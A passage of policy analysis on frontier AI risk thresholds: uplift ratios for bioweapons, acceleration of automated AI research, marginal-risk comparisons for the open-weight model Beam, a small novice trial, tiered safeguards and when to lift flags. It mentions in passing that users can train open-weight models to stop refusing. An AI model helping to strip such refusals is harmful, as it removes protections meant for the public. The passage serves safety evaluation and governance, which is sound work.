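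Anterola and colleagues sketch a future biological standard based on a ratio, for example a doubling. It would also require the model's help to be concentrated in the mainly physical stages, such as obtaining materials and spreading the agent. A model would meet the ratio requirement if the ratio exceeded two at the 90th percentile of simulated estimates. Because a one-in-ten chance of a doubling would be enough, the standard would still produce precautionary flags. It needs expert estimates that don't exist yet.

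For automated AI research, they measure the speed of progress and don't try to model harm. The threshold is progress at least five times as fast as a company's earlier trend, for at least three months. A company that just meets it makes fifteen months of normal progress in three, which puts it twelve months ahead of its earlier trend. The standard Anthropic was using when they wrote, two years of progress in one, represents the same gain.

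The Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress by combining many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores rose by 16 points in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, or about 44 points a year. The earlier trend, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was about 16 points a year. Progress was therefore about 2.7 times as fast as the earlier trend, well short of five times.

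This rule would prevent flags based only on high scores in research tests, but it could miss a slower acceleration. If progress stayed at 2.7 times the trend for a year, the company would gain about 20 months of extra progress without crossing the threshold, which is based on a gain of 12 months. The rule would also flag acceleration late, because developers make the progress it measures before the new model can help with research.

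### Comparing a model with those already available

In a marginal-risk comparison, a developer assesses only whether its model would add to existing danger, so it doesn't need to estimate total harm. Reflection AI used this approach for Beam, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). It rates Beam's risk as "Limited" in biology, chemistry, hacking and loss of control, meaning that Beam adds no material danger relative to comparable open-weight models.

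Beam looks more worrying when compared with human experts. It scored 52 per cent on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts scored 21 per cent. On a test about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, it scored 61 per cent, about twice the reference figure for experts. But two of the twelve comparison models scored higher than Beam on the virology test, and four others were within about a percentage point of it on the pathogen test. A developer that had to show its model was far from the danger level would probably have flagged Beam.

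A marginal-risk comparison can prevent flags that would protect nobody, because C_miss in the cost rule is small if attackers can download an equally useful model. The argument is strongest when the alternatives are open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw, and much weaker when the alternative is behind filters that keep attackers from using it freely. Meta made a similar comparison before releasing the weights of its coding model.

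Reflection AI also ran a small trial. Twenty people without a scientific or technical education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model. An expert graded the plans.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

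One Kimi participant scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's points. Reflection AI acknowledges that the trial was too small for a statistically significant result and treats it as one piece of evidence among several. But it also concludes that neither model offers novices material help with biological weapons, which the trial can't show.

One reason is that the trial compared the two models only with each other. Measuring uplift requires a group without either model.

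The other is the number of participants. One of the ten people with Beam scored above zero, which is compatible with a true rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Even if 40 per cent of novices could score above zero with one model and 10 per cent with the other, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only about 15 per cent of the time. To show that Beam adds little, Reflection AI would need to set the largest acceptable difference in advance and recruit enough people to rule out anything larger.

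Beam's low scores may also reflect its refusals. It refused 65 per cent of the high-risk requests in a separate biology test, compared with at most 36 per cent for Kimi K3. Since users can train an open-weight model not to refuse, a comparison of the two models' abilities should use versions that don't refuse.

Even accurate comparisons allow the gradual drift described earlier if each developer uses the previous release as its baseline. Beam, for example, is now part of the baseline for the next open-weight model. If each new model made novices 10 per cent more likely to succeed than the one before, they would be 2.6 times as likely to succeed after ten releases.

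A developer can limit this drift by comparing each new model with both the models now available and a fixed set of older tools. If the new model adds little to what current models can do but a lot to what the older tools could do, restricting it may be pointless, but the danger has still grown. Governments could then address the danger in other ways, such as requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

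### Safeguards in steps

Uncertainty about a model matters less if the developer has an easy response available. According to Koessler and colleagues, Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The gap between these limits leaves room for intermediate measures.

A made-up example shows how an intermediate step can reduce both errors. Suppose a dangerous model without safeguards would do 100 units of harm. Full safeguards cost 1 unit and prevent 90 per cent of the harm. Light safeguards cost 0.2 units and prevent 60 per cent. The cheapest choice depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous:

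| Chance that the model is dangerous | If only full safeguards exist | If light safeguards exist too |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3% | None | None |
| 0.3% to 1.1% | None | Light |
| 1.1% to 2.7% | Full | Light |
| Above 2.7% | Full | Full |

In the second row, models that would have had no protection now get some. In the third row, users of models that are probably harmless face a smaller burden, but protection is somewhat weaker if one of those models turns out to be dangerous.

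Developers already use versions of this. OpenAI's framework has two levels, Google DeepMind gives early warnings below its thresholds, and several companies offer vetted access. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes that standards bodies draw up a common list of precursory capabilities, the component abilities that make up a dangerous one. Developers could use it to decide when to begin each step.

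More steps also mean more boundaries to dispute, and a developer may choose the light safeguards because they are cheap rather than because they are enough. Intermediate steps are hard to apply to open-weight models, since a developer can't add filters or vet users once people have downloaded the weights.

### When to lift a flag

If a developer flags a model because it can't rule out danger, it should lift the flag only when it can rule danger out. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could set a danger threshold in advance, run a large laboratory trial with the model's safeguards off, and lift the flag if the top of the confidence interval stayed below the threshold. Neither a year without an attack nor a trial like Reflection AI's would be enough to lift the flag.

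Slow tests suit this purpose because reviewers can wait for the results. If a trial showed that Opus 4 was harmless, Anthropic could no longer justify flagging later models by comparison with it and would have to test a newer model directly.

A developer might also lift a correct flag because conditions have changed. Defenders may have fixed the flaws a model could exploit, or open-weight models may now offer the same help. The second reason needs care because it can bring back the drift in standards.

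Anthropic kept the option of removing the Opus 4 safeguards, and the EU AI Act lets providers of designated models ask for a reassessment. But neither arrangement requires anyone to gather evidence for such a change, and Anthropic no longer runs uplift trials on its leading models.

A review date would be safer than an expiry date. An expiry date would force a decision, but it would also let a developer remove safeguards from a dangerous model by doing nothing. With a review date, the safeguards would stay in place, and the developer would have to publish, perhaps once a year, what result would lift the flag and what it had done to get that result. Pistillo suggests a suitable format, the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. He wants developers to write safety cases at several stages of development and release, and to adjust their safeguards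 to their confidence in the argument.

When the evidence supports lifting a flag, developers should turn off the request filters first. These filters burden users the most, and developers can turn them back on if new evidence shows that the model is dangerous. Developers should remove protection for the weights last, because they can't recover stolen copies.
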